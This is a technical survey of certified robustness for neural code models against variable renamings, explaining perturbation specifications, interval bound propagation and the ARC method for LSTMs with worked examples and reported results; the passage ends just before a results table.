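# Certified robustness of code models to renamings and rewrites

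## What a robustness certificate for a code model claims

A code model is a neural network that takes all or part of a program as input. Some code models write or complete programs, but those covered here mostly assign labels. In defect detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a fault. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In type inference, it predicts the type of each variable or expression, such as number or string, in a language like JavaScript, where programmers do not have to declare types. Developers usually start with a network such as CodeBERT, which has already been trained on a large body of code, and train it further on labelled examples of the task.

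Renaming a variable throughout a function does not change what the function does, but it may change a code model's answer. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that no change on a given list can alter the label the model assigns to one particular program.

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, give a short C function as an example (the comments are added here):

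```c
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse)  /* two parameters */
{
    FFTContext *s = av_malloc(sizeof(*s));       /* reserve memory */
    if (s && ff_fft_init(s, nbits, inverse))     /* set-up went wrong? */
        av_freep(&s);                            /* then release it */
    return s;
}
```

CodeBERT classifies this function as defective. Renaming `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, in both the parameter list and the call, changes the classification to not defective. According to Han and colleagues, the function is defective, because it may return a pointer to memory it has already released. Even if they are mistaken, one of CodeBERT's two answers must be wrong, because the two versions behave identically. A change like this, which alters a program's text but not its behaviour, is called a semantics-preserving transformation.

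### The evidence from 2020 and since

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) gave an early demonstration that renaming a variable can change a model's prediction. The model predicted a method's name from its body, and it correctly predicted `escape` for a Java method that escapes special characters in a string. Yefet, Alon and Yahav chose two wrong names, `contains` and `done`, as targets. The model predicted `contains` when they renamed the method's only parameter from `txt` to `expres`, and `done` when they renamed it to `claimed`.

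Two papers from 2020 measured how often such examples occur. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, studied type inference for JavaScript and TypeScript with five network architectures. After standard training, the models predicted between 82.6% and 89.3% of types correctly. Bielik and Vechev then counted a prediction as robust only if the model was either correct or abstained under every valid modification of the program. By this measure the same models scored between 44.9% and 52.4%. Besides renaming, the modifications included changes such as replacing the number 2 with 7, which can alter what the program computes but are valid here because they preserve its types. The robustness figures are upper estimates because nobody can run a model on every valid modification. The attack ran for 1,000 rounds of renaming and 300 rounds of structural changes, and a prediction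 counted as robust if none of these broke it.

Adversarial training trains the model on the worst modifications that an attack can find. On its own, it raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 percentage points. Bielik and Vechev did better by also letting the model abstain and by removing the parts of the program that a prediction does not need. This raised the robustness of one of their graph networks from 52.1% to 67.0%, with an accuracy of 87.7%, but still left about a third of its predictions open to attack.

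*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) studies models that predict method names in Java and Python. It defines a *k*-adversary as an attacker who may apply a sequence of *k* transformations from a fixed set and who succeeds if the prediction changes. The eight transformations were renaming a local variable, renaming a parameter, renaming a field, adding dead code, inserting a print statement, wrapping the body in a try/catch block, unrolling a loop, and replacing `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression. On one Java dataset, a standard sequence model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) of 32.3, which fell to 17.2 after one transformation and 9.8 after five. The attack tried only a random sample of the 8⁵ (32,768) possible five-step sequences, so the worst-case score could be lower than 9.8.

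A certificate matters even without a malicious attacker. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) treats renaming as a common refactoring and reserves the word "robustness" for the adversarial setting. Ordinary refactoring suggests measuring the average over typical changes, while an adversary suggests measuring the worst case. A certificate covers both settings because it applies to every change on the list.

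The models of 2020 were small, but later models have the same problem. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) reports that renaming lowered average performance by 55.4% on function naming, but by only 12.3% on code classification and 8.9% on defect detection. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) tested vulnerability detection with six large language models and UniXcoder, a smaller transformer trained for that task, and found that renaming attacks worked on all of them. In code search, which is not a labelling task, *CLARC* (2026) reports that every model tested on C and C++ did much worse when neutral or random names replaced the original identifiers.

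### Writing down the permitted changes

A proof about all permitted changes needs an exact statement of what they are. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, supplied a small language for this purpose. They designed it for text and tested it on news articles and film reviews, not on code. A specification is a set of pairs

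S = {(T₁, d₁), …, (Tₙ, dₙ)}

in which each T is a transformation and d is the maximum number of times that it may apply. A transformation has two parts. The match condition, in practice a regular expression, picks out the pieces of the input that T may change. The replacement rule lists what may stand in the place of a matched piece.

The perturbation space S(x) is the set of everything the specification allows one to make from an input x. Each member comes from replacing non-overlapping matching pieces of x, at most dᵢ for each Tᵢ, with one of their alternatives. Replacing no pieces gives x itself. For example, suppose x is the sentence "the film is good", one transformation deletes "the", and another changes "good" to "fine" or "great", each at most once. There are two options for the first word and three for the last, so S(x) contains six sentences.

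In this language, all matches refer to the original input, and no piece changes twice. The *k*-adversary instead applies its transformations one after another, so a later step can rename a variable that an earlier step inserted. These restrictions make the language somewhat less general, but they also make the perturbation space finite and give it a structure that a proof can use. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni first used the language to train models, then certified recurrent networks over spaces of programmable transformations in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021).

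### Why renaming does not fit the language directly

The match condition picks out separate stretches of text, but a variable usually occurs in several places. In the C function above, `nbits` occurs twice. Suppose T matches `nbits` and replaces it with `bits` or `order`, with a maximum of two uses. The replacement rule acts on each occurrence separately, so S(x) contains 3 × 3 = 9 strings. Only three are consistent: the original and the two versions with the same new name in both places. The other six pass an undeclared variable to `ff_fft_init`, so a compiler would reject them.

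One could still prove robustness over all nine strings, and the proof would cover the three valid programs. But it would also have to cover the other six strings, which nobody will submit. If the model errs on one of those, the certificate fails even if the model is right on all three valid programs. The number of extra strings grows quickly. With 1,000 candidate names and two occurrences, there are 1,002,001 versions in all, of which only 1,001 are consistent.

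A specification for code should therefore match all occurrences of an identifier together, and d should count identifiers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this by turning the program into a sketch, in which numbered holes replace the names. Holes that share a number are always filled with the same name. Han and colleagues also select whole identifiers and change each one everywhere it occurs.

A consistent renaming can still be invalid, because the new name may already be in use. Renaming `nbits` to `inverse` would give the C function two parameters with the same name, and it would no longer compile. A collision is harder to notice when the program still compiles. If a function reads a global variable called `limit` and someone renames a parameter to `limit`, those reads now return the parameter, and the program does something different. Ramakrishnan and colleagues guard against part of this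 problem by requiring that different holes in a sketch receive different names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes more checks for a type-inference experiment. The renamed program must parse and compile, each variable's occurrences must still refer to the same declaration, and the two programs must be alpha-equivalent, meaning identical except for the names of their bound variables. Even in that experiment, an automatic analysis decided which names were eligible, and no person independently reviewed the decisions.

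Some names are defined outside the function. `av_malloc` and `ff_fft_init` belong to a library, so a valid renaming would have to change the library as well. Similarly, renaming an object's field inside one method preserves behaviour only if the rest of the program is changed to match, and a model that takes one method at a time as input lacks the information to check this. In the C function, this leaves `nbits`, `inverse` and `s` free to rename.

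Renaming can also change the length of the input. A network's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A short name may be a single token, while `CPUArchState` may take three or more. Each occurrence of a name with more tokens than the original pushes everything after it to a later position. This matters because some proof techniques, including the abstraction of Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, need every member of the perturbation space to have the same length. Nor does limiting the number of changed identifiers limit the number of changed tokens, since renaming one identifier with ten occurrences changes at least ten tokens.

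### The certificate

Write f(x) for the label that the model assigns to program x. The certificate for x is the statement

f(z) = f(x) for every z in S(x).

A certification method takes the model, the program and the specification, and either issues this certificate or abstains. The method is sound if it never certifies a program x when the model gives some member of S(x) a different label. Soundness does not require the method to certify every robust program, so a method that always abstains is sound but useless.

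The terms for the different kinds of guarantee come from work on image classifiers, surveyed in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). They apply to code models once S(x) replaces the small region around an image. A deterministic method never certifies a program if some member of S(x) changes the label. One such method replaces the numbers inside the network with lower and upper bounds and checks that the label holds for everything between them. A statistical method ("probabilistic" in the survey) may wrongly certify a program whose label some permitted change would alter, but only with a probability of at most α, which the user sets beforehand. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 such programs, one should expect at most one false certificate on average. The usual statistical method labels a program by majority vote over random variants of it and derives the guarantee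 from the size of the majority, so the guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not the original model.

A method may decline to certify an input because some permitted change flips the label, or because its analysis is too coarse to show that none does. A complete method declines only for the first reason. Li and colleagues point out that complete verification is NP-complete and that existing complete methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size. Most practical methods are incomplete, so their tightness, meaning how close the certified set comes to the largest set over which the label is constant, matters as much as their soundness.

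A certificate does not show that the model's label is correct. A model that labels every program "no defect" would receive a certificate for every program, under any specification. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test programs that the model labels correctly and for which the method also issues a certificate. If half of the test programs are defective, the constant model's certified accuracy is 50%. A certificate also does not show that the programs in S(x) behave alike. If the specification allows a renaming with a hidden collision, the proof covers the renamed program too and guarantees that the model gives it the original label, even though the correct label may have changed.

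In 2020, Bielik and Vechev noted that such proofs were possible for code in some cases, because their models needed so small a part of the program that one could try every valid renaming. They called scalable and precise proofs by interval bounds an open problem for realistic networks. In March 2026, Han and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their work was the first to establish certified robustness for neural code models.

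### Why a failed attack proves nothing

This report's running example is a function with 7 identifiers and 1,000 candidate names for each. There are 7 × 1,000 = 7,000 ways to rename one identifier. There are 21 ways to choose two identifiers, so renaming two gives 21 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 21 million programs. (If all identifiers draw on the same list, two can't take the same name, which lowers this total by only 0.1%.) Renaming three gives 35 billion, and renaming all seven gives 10²¹. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the number of possible renamings for a function with n arguments is roughly the vocabulary size to the power n. They also prove that finding the worst sequence of transformations is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof relies on a transformation constructed for the purpose, so it does not show that renaming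 alone is that hard.

An attack that tries 1,000 of the programs with up to two renamings covers about one in 21,000. If exactly one program flips the label, 1,000 random tries will find it with a probability of roughly 0.005%. Real attacks improve on random search by using the network's gradient to guess which names will do the most damage. The difference can be large. In the experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, giving a parameter a random new name lowered the code2seq model's F1 by 0.3 points, and choosing the name by gradient lowered it by 4.7. Someone who had run only the random attack would have concluded that parameter names hardly affected the model. Even if all known attacks fail, a better one may exist.

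When the perturbation space is small enough to try every member, one can measure how much an attack misses by comparing accuracy under the attack with exhaustive accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly at every point of S(x). Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni made this comparison for text models that read one character at a time, using HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. The specification allowed up to two insertions and two substitutions of neighbouring keyboard characters near the start of a news article, and up to one of each anywhere in a film review.

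| Text and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under HotFlip (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, normal training | 87.5 | 79.1 | 59.0 |
| Film reviews, normal training | 77.0 | 51.0 | 24.4 |
| Film reviews, training against HotFlip | 76.1 | 70.4 | 33.4 |

For news articles, the attack missed errors worth 20 points of accuracy. The last row is more worrying, because training against HotFlip raised accuracy under HotFlip by 19 points but exhaustive accuracy by only 9. The gap between apparent and true robustness therefore widened from 27 points to 37. These results are for typing errors in English, and the size of the gap for renamed variables may be quite different. Any error would still overstate robustness, because testing with an attack counts only the failures that the attack finds.

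This fixes the order of the three figures, provided that they refer to the same model, test inputs and specification:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

When every member of S(x) can be enumerated, exhaustive accuracy measures true robust accuracy. If a sound method certifies a program x that the model labels correctly, the model is right on every member of S(x), so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. If the model is right on every member of S(x), no attack within S(x) can succeed, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. For statistical certificates, the first bound holds up to the stated probability of error.

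Suppose that, out of 100 test functions, a method certifies 40 correct labels as robust and the best attack fails to change 70 correct labels. The true number of robust correct labels is between 40 and 70. The other 30 labels may include robust ones that the method could not certify and vulnerable ones that the attack failed to change, but these bounds don't show how many there are of each. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof can raise the lower one.

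## Interval proofs over sets of alternative names

No computer can run a model on all 10²¹ renamed versions of a function with seven identifiers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead runs the network once on a region that contains all of them. It replaces each number inside the network with an interval that contains every value the number could take. If the output intervals prove that the original label always has the highest score, no allowed renaming can change the label. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice on a single input, however many names the specification allows.

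### From a list of names to an interval

To compute with a name, a network first looks up the name's embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents it. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a variable may have any of three names.

| Name | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| `len` | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| `size` | 0.4 | −0.1 |

IBP encloses these three points in the smallest possible box, so x₁ lies in [0.2, 0.5] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.3]. The box also contains many points that are not the embedding of any name.

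The box then passes through the network layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the box by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width in each direction. The layer turns these into

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

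where |W| is W without its minus signs. A negative weight turns an interval around but does not make it narrower, so the signs play no part in the radius.

Many networks apply ReLU between linear layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so IBP only needs to apply ReLU to both ends of the interval. The last layer gives the margin, which is the original label's score minus a competing label's score. IBP certifies the program if the margin's lower bound is positive for every competing label.

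Take a small network with two labels and

margin = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3.

1. The input box has centre (0.35, 0.1) and radius (0.15, 0.2).
2. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The new centres are 0.45 and 0.25, and both radii are 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. This gives the intervals [0.1, 0.8] and [−0.1, 0.6].
3. ReLU leaves [0.1, 0.8] as it is and changes [−0.1, 0.6] to [0, 0.6].
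4. The lowest possible margin is 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.2, and the highest is 0.8 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.1.

The interval [−0.2, 1.1] contains negative numbers, so IBP does not certify the program. But none of the three names changes the label, because the margin is 0.5 for `n`, 0.9 for `len` and 0.1 for `size`. The label is also constant over the whole box. Wherever x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin equals 2x₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.1. Wherever x₁ < x₂, it equals x₁ + x₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.4. The proof therefore fails only because the interval is too wide.

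### Why the interval is too wide

The bound of −0.2 combines two values that cannot occur together, since x₁ + x₂ equals 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.2, and x₁ − x₂ equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.5. After the first layer, IBP keeps two separate intervals and does not record that both depend on the same x₁. Researchers call this the dependency problem.

One remedy is to split the box. Cutting the range of x₁ into four equal pieces and running IBP on each raises the lower bound to 0.025 in every piece, which proves that the label is constant across the box. This works for two numbers, but halving every coordinate of a 300-number embedding would produce 2³⁰⁰ boxes.

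Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network whose output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y), for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Plain intervals give [0, 22], while simplifying the formula to x + 2y first gives the exact range, [6, 16]. Formulas stay exact through linear layers, but a ReLU whose input may be either positive or negative has no single linear formula, so Wang and colleagues go back to a plain interval there. In the example with three names, x₁ − x₂ may be either positive or negative, so their method would still give a lower bound of −0.2. Sloping linear bounds on the ReLU, which the next section explains, raise the lower bound to about 0.06 and complete the proof.

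The last layer has a simpler fix. Suppose the two labels have scores h and h − 0.1, where h lies in [0, 1]. Bounding the scores separately gives a lowest margin of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, although the true margin is always 0.1. Gowal and colleagues subtract one label's weights from the other's before applying the bounds, so h cancels.

Intervals that are too wide can stop a verifier from certifying a robust prediction, but they never produce a false certificate, because the final interval still contains every possible margin. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) comes out as 1. A verifier bounds the result for one order, and the hardware that runs the model may use another. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that IBP is therefore not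 sound in general for deployed networks.

### Training a network to suit the proof

On a network trained in the ordinary way, IBP usually proves very little. Gowal and colleagues changed the network instead of the proof. During training, they minimised

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss).

The ordinary loss measures how badly the network does on the original input. For the worst-case loss, they gave the correct label its lowest possible score under IBP and every other label its highest. The bounds come from ordinary network operations, so the usual training algorithm can adjust the weights to narrow them. They started training with κ = 1 and a zero-width box, then gradually lowered κ and widened the box. Training was unstable without such a schedule.

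Gowal and colleagues tested this on images. For changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, their method reduced the share of handwritten digits without a verified correct label from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. For small colour photographs and a smaller permitted change, the share fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. The earlier methods had used tighter bounds that took more computation, so the gain came from the network adapting to the loose ones. But Gowal and colleagues obtained these percentages with an exact solver, and IBP alone might have verified fewer images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

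### Word substitutions: Jia and colleagues

Two papers from September 2019 brought IBP from images to text. Both are early results on small networks, and neither tested code.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a text at once. Each word had at most eight alternatives, all close neighbours in a set of embeddings that keeps antonyms apart. They used a language model to remove alternatives that made the sentence much less likely. The median film review had 10³¹ permitted versions, and one had 10²⁷¹.

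They trained models for two tasks. The first was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. For this they used an average of word embeddings, a convolutional network (which slides a small window along the text) and an LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time). The second was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, when the attacker could change only one of the two. For this they used an averaging model and one with attention, which weights each word by its relevance to the others.

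LSTMs and attention multiply two uncertain numbers, which the rules for linear layers and ReLU do not cover. Jia and colleagues added a rule that computes the products of the endpoints and takes the smallest and largest as the bounds. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. They also added a rule for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. A word's weight is greatest when its own score is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible.

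Their training loss was again a weighted sum, with a weight on the worst-case bound of 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for sentence pairs. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most damaging texts found so far.

| Task and model | Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
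| Film reviews, convolutional | With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Film reviews, convolutional | IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | IBP | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Sentence pairs, attention | Ordinary | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| Sentence pairs, attention | IBP | 73.7 | 72.4 |

The convolutional network trained with IBP has a true robust accuracy between 74.2% and 75.0% on the 1,000 test reviews. The true robust accuracy of the one trained with random substitutions could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. IBP training thus made the network more robust and its robustness much more tightly bounded. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

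IBP training lowered accuracy on unchanged inputs, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on reviews and from 83% to 79% for the averaging model on sentence pairs. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. Larger networks did not recover the lost accuracy on reviews. The IBP-trained network reached only 86% on its training data, so overfitting did not cause the drop.

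Two details of the set-up matter for code. Jia and colleagues passed each embedding through an extra trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training could move the alternatives for a word into a more compact, box-like shape. Without this layer, certified accuracy on the development data never exceeded 52.2%, while the same kind of network with the layer reached 72.5%. They also deleted all words that had no entry in the list of substitutions, because training would otherwise have pushed the network to rely on words that the attacker could not change. In a program, such reliance might be an advantage, because a defect detector that relied on operators and library calls and ignored the names of local variables would be legitimately robust to renaming.

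### Synonyms and typing errors: Huang and colleagues

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed at most δ substitutions. A single box cannot express this limit, because a box that allows a change at any position also contains the text with changes at every position. They therefore took each text with one substitution, multiplied its difference from the original by δ, passed the result through the first layer, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each output. These bounds cover every combination of up to δ substitutions, and they used ordinary IBP from the second layer onward.

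Huang and colleagues considered two kinds of change, synonyms and typing errors, with one neighbouring key allowed for each character. The limit on changes, δ, was three for film reviews and two for news articles. The networks had a single convolutional layer followed by at most three linear layers. During training, the weight on the ordinary loss fell from 1 to 0.25. HotFlip was the attack in both training and testing. Huang and colleagues could compute exhaustive accuracy for small δ, which allows a direct comparison with adversarial training.

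| Text and change | Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under HotFlip (%) | Exhaustive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typing errors | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Film reviews, typing errors | IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News articles, typing errors | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
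| News articles, typing errors | IBP | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Compared with ordinary training, IBP lowered accuracy on unchanged text by 5.6 points for typing errors in film reviews, 3.1 for synonyms and 1.9 for news articles. Its exhaustive accuracy was 47 points higher than that of adversarial training for typing errors in film reviews, but only 2 points higher for synonyms. A film review had at most 5,136 versions with synonyms but up to 1.4 million with typing errors, and HotFlip is more likely to miss the worst case in a larger set. Renaming produces even larger sets, which suggests that code could benefit from IBP training if the bounds remain tight enough to train with.

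The exhaustive figures measure how robust the networks are, not how often IBP could prove it. Huang and colleagues show the share of examples that IBP could verify only in graphs. They report that this share was comparable to the exhaustive figure for the network trained with IBP against typing errors in film reviews. For networks trained in other ways, the bounds were very loose. Bringing the embeddings of synonyms closer together raised the number of examples that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to become looser in deeper networks, and they did not test recurrent networks or attention.

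### Later work on text

More recent papers on word substitution report higher certified accuracy than IBP. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a matrix M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the permitted range. If each input j changes by δⱼ, output i can change by at most the sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| over all j. They penalise large entries of M during training, and claim a certified accuracy of 84.3% on film reviews, about 16.7% above IBP. Their formula for an LSTM bounds only one step of the network, so a certificate for a whole review must also account for how a change grows from word to word.

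In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a penalty on curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change. They claim 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% above the slope method alone. Their published bound adds a curvature term, which is never negative, to the slope term. Since M already bounds the slope everywhere, this addition can only loosen the bound for a given network. Any real improvement must therefore come from how the penalty changes the network during training.

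### A variable that occurs more than once

All these methods let each word of the text vary separately. This is right for a film review, where someone may replace one "good" with "fine" and leave the next one alone, but not for a consistent renaming.

Suppose that a variable occurs twice and that

margin = 0.1 + a − b,

where a and b are the embeddings of the two occurrences, here a single number each, and both range over [−1, 1]. After any consistent renaming, a equals b, so the margin is always 0.1 and the label never changes. IBP gives each occurrence its own interval. The centre of the margin is 0.1 and its radius is 1 + 1 = 2, so the interval is [−1.9, 2.1] and the proof fails.

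IBP remains sound, because the set it checks, in which each occurrence varies separately, includes every consistent renaming. But this failure is harder to repair than the one in the example with three names. In that example, no point in the box had a negative margin, and a better calculation could have shown this. Here the margin really is −1.9 when a = −1 and b = 1, which is a half-renamed program that the model would label differently. As long as a method treats the two occurrences as separate inputs, tighter bounds cannot produce a certificate. The slope method of Bouri and Saoud fails for the same reason, since it also adds |δ| for each occurrence and arrives at −1.9.

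How much precision is lost by using a separate interval for each occurrence of a variable depends on the network. A model that averages the embeddings loses none at this step, because every occurrence has the same positive weight and nothing can cancel. Precision is lost when the network treats positions differently. If a linear layer gives the m occurrences independent random weights, normally distributed around zero, the separate intervals produce a radius that is on average √m times as large as necessary. With nine occurrences, the interval would be about three times as wide as necessary after a single layer.

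### One symbolic variable for all occurrences

The natural fix is to use one symbol for the variable's embedding at every occurrence. If e is this embedding and Wₚ denotes the weights that a linear layer applies at position p, the occurrences together contribute (ΣWₚ)e, summed over their positions. The radius becomes |ΣWₚ|r instead of Σ|Wₚ|r. The new radius is never larger, and it is smaller whenever weights of opposite sign cancel. In the example, the weights are 1 and −1, so the radius is zero, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

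This is the dependency problem again, with occurrences of a variable in place of uses of x₁. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) attributes the problem to operands that stand for the same variable but vary independently within their bounds, a description that fits renaming exactly. Some existing tools keep shared symbols, including zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as lists of linear expressions with common symbols.

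Sharing a symbol is easy in the first linear layer and harder after that. The convolutional networks of Huang and colleagues read five words or ten characters at a time. With a window of five tokens, two occurrences twenty tokens apart never enter the same window, so their contributions are combined only in a later layer. They can cancel there only if the expression in e is carried through the ReLUs in between, and it loses precision at every ReLU whose input may have either sign. In a transformer such as CodeBERT, attention layers combine the occurrences, which involves multiplying uncertain numbers by each other.

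The first-layer calculation of Huang and colleagues could be adapted to use programs with one consistently renamed identifier instead of texts with one substituted word. A function with 7 identifiers and 1,000 candidate names would require passing 7,000 programs through the first layer. Each program has the same new name at every occurrence, so the first layer's bounds would cover half-renamed versions of a single variable only where the convex region around these programs requires it. In the example, every renamed program has a margin of 0.1, so the lower and upper bounds would both be 0.1. Multiplying the differences by δ would still cover up to δ renamings, because different identifiers occupy different positions. From the second layer on, however, the link between distant occurrences would be lost as before.

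Neither repair deals with the number and variety of names. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight alternatives with similar meanings, whose embeddings lie close together. A variable can have almost any name, and the embeddings of `i`, `buffer` and `CPUArchState` may be far apart. If each coordinate of 1,000 names followed a normal distribution, the box would be about 6.5 standard deviations wide along each coordinate. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that when any symbol may replace any other, the box must span the whole vocabulary, and that earlier work avoided this by using small sets of synonyms. For code, a specification could offer a short list of plausible names for each variable, but the certificate would then cover only those names. The names must also have the same number of tokens as the original, because IBP computes a separate box for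 each position.

No published work appears to have tried a shared symbol on code or certified a code model with plain IBP. Han and colleagues certify code models by hiding identifiers at random, which requires no bounds on the network's internal values. The evidence so far for interval proofs on code comes from small text classifiers, whose inputs do not have to keep repeated names consistent.

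## Proofs for recurrent, tree and transformer models

The interval proofs of 2019 gave each position in a text its own box, so every permitted version had to have the same length. They couldn't handle deleting a word, because every later word then moves one place forward. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction for LSTMs with ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification). It accepts specifications in their language of match conditions and replacement rules, which can insert or delete words. Most current code models are transformers, which process all tokens together and need different methods.

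### How ARC handles insertions and deletions

An LSTM reads a text from left to right and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on everything it has read. The last state determines the label. Versions of a text that begin the same way have the same states up to the first difference, so a verifier can compute those states once. The number of different states still grows with the number of versions, so ARC puts states into a common box if the LSTM reaches them after the same number of original tokens and each transformation has been applied the same number of times.

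Suppose that there is one transformation, and let B(j, k) be the box after the first j original tokens with exactly k changes. Two cases lead to it:

1. **No change here.** The version keeps token j. ARC passes B(j − 1, k) and token j through the LSTM with interval arithmetic.
2. **A transformation ends here.** The version replaces the last s original tokens with t new ones. ARC starts from B(j − s, k − 1) and passes the t new tokens through the LSTM. If there are several alternatives, it encloses their embeddings in a box. A deletion has no new tokens, so the earlier box carries over unchanged.

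B(j, k) is the join of the two results, the smallest box that contains both. After the last token, ARC joins the boxes for all permitted values of k and checks that the label is constant over the joined box. With several transformations, k becomes a list with one count for each.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the string "to the movie" and a transformation that deletes "to" or "the". Suppose the specification permits one deletion, and consider a toy network whose state is a single number, starting at 0. Each new state is half the old state plus the word's embedding, which is 1 for "to", 2 for "the" and 4 for "movie".

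| Original words read | No deletion | One deletion |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 1 | 0 |
| "to the" | 2.5 | [1, 2] |
| "to the movie" | 5.25 | [4.5, 5] |

The interval [1, 2] joins two cases. If "to" was deleted, "the" is kept and the value becomes 0/2 + 2 = 2. If "to" was kept, "the" is deleted and the value stays at 1. "Movie" is kept in both cases, so the last step halves [1, 2] and adds 4, which gives [4.5, 5]. The final join is [4.5, 5.25].

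The three permitted strings give 5.25, 5 and 4.5, so the ends of the interval are exact here. The interval also contains values such as 4.75 that no permitted string produces. The LSTMs of Zhang and colleagues had states of 100 numbers or more, and the dependency problem makes the boxes for such states even looser.

The number of LSTM steps grows in proportion to

L × n × d₁ × … × dₙ,

where L is the length of the text, n is the number of transformations and each d is a maximum number of uses. In a text of 100 words, deleting up to three arbitrary words gives up to 166,751 versions. ARC needs 394 steps, each on intervals. Reading every version separately would take more than 16 million.

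ARC also covers LSTMs that read in both directions, by reversing the text and the transformations. If the network applies attention to all the LSTM's states, ARC must also keep boxes for states in the middle of a transformation. For example, when two words swap places, the network passes through a state in which it has read only the second word.

For a recurrent code model, this solves half of the renaming problem, the change in name length. Case 2 allows t to differ from s, so a one-token name can become a three-token name. Each transformation has a fixed t, so names of different lengths need separate transformations, but the method does not change. The other half, giving every occurrence of a variable the same new name, is harder. The join discards which new name each version uses, so the next occurrence can get a different one. ARC could keep a separate series of boxes for each choice,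 but with 7 identifiers and 1,000 candidate names, allowing a single renaming would take 7,000 series, one for each renamed program.

### What ARC certified

All the experiments used English film reviews. IMDB contains whole reviews and SST2 contains sentences, all labelled positive or negative. SST contains similar sentences in the form of parse trees and uses five labels. The transformations delete a stop word such as "the" or "and", duplicate a word, or replace a word with a synonym. Zhang and colleagues combined these transformations in pairs and allowed up to two uses of each.

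The following table gives certified accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy, in per cent. "HotFlip" means adversarial training against the HotFlip attack. "ARC" means IBP training with the worst-case loss that ARC computes.

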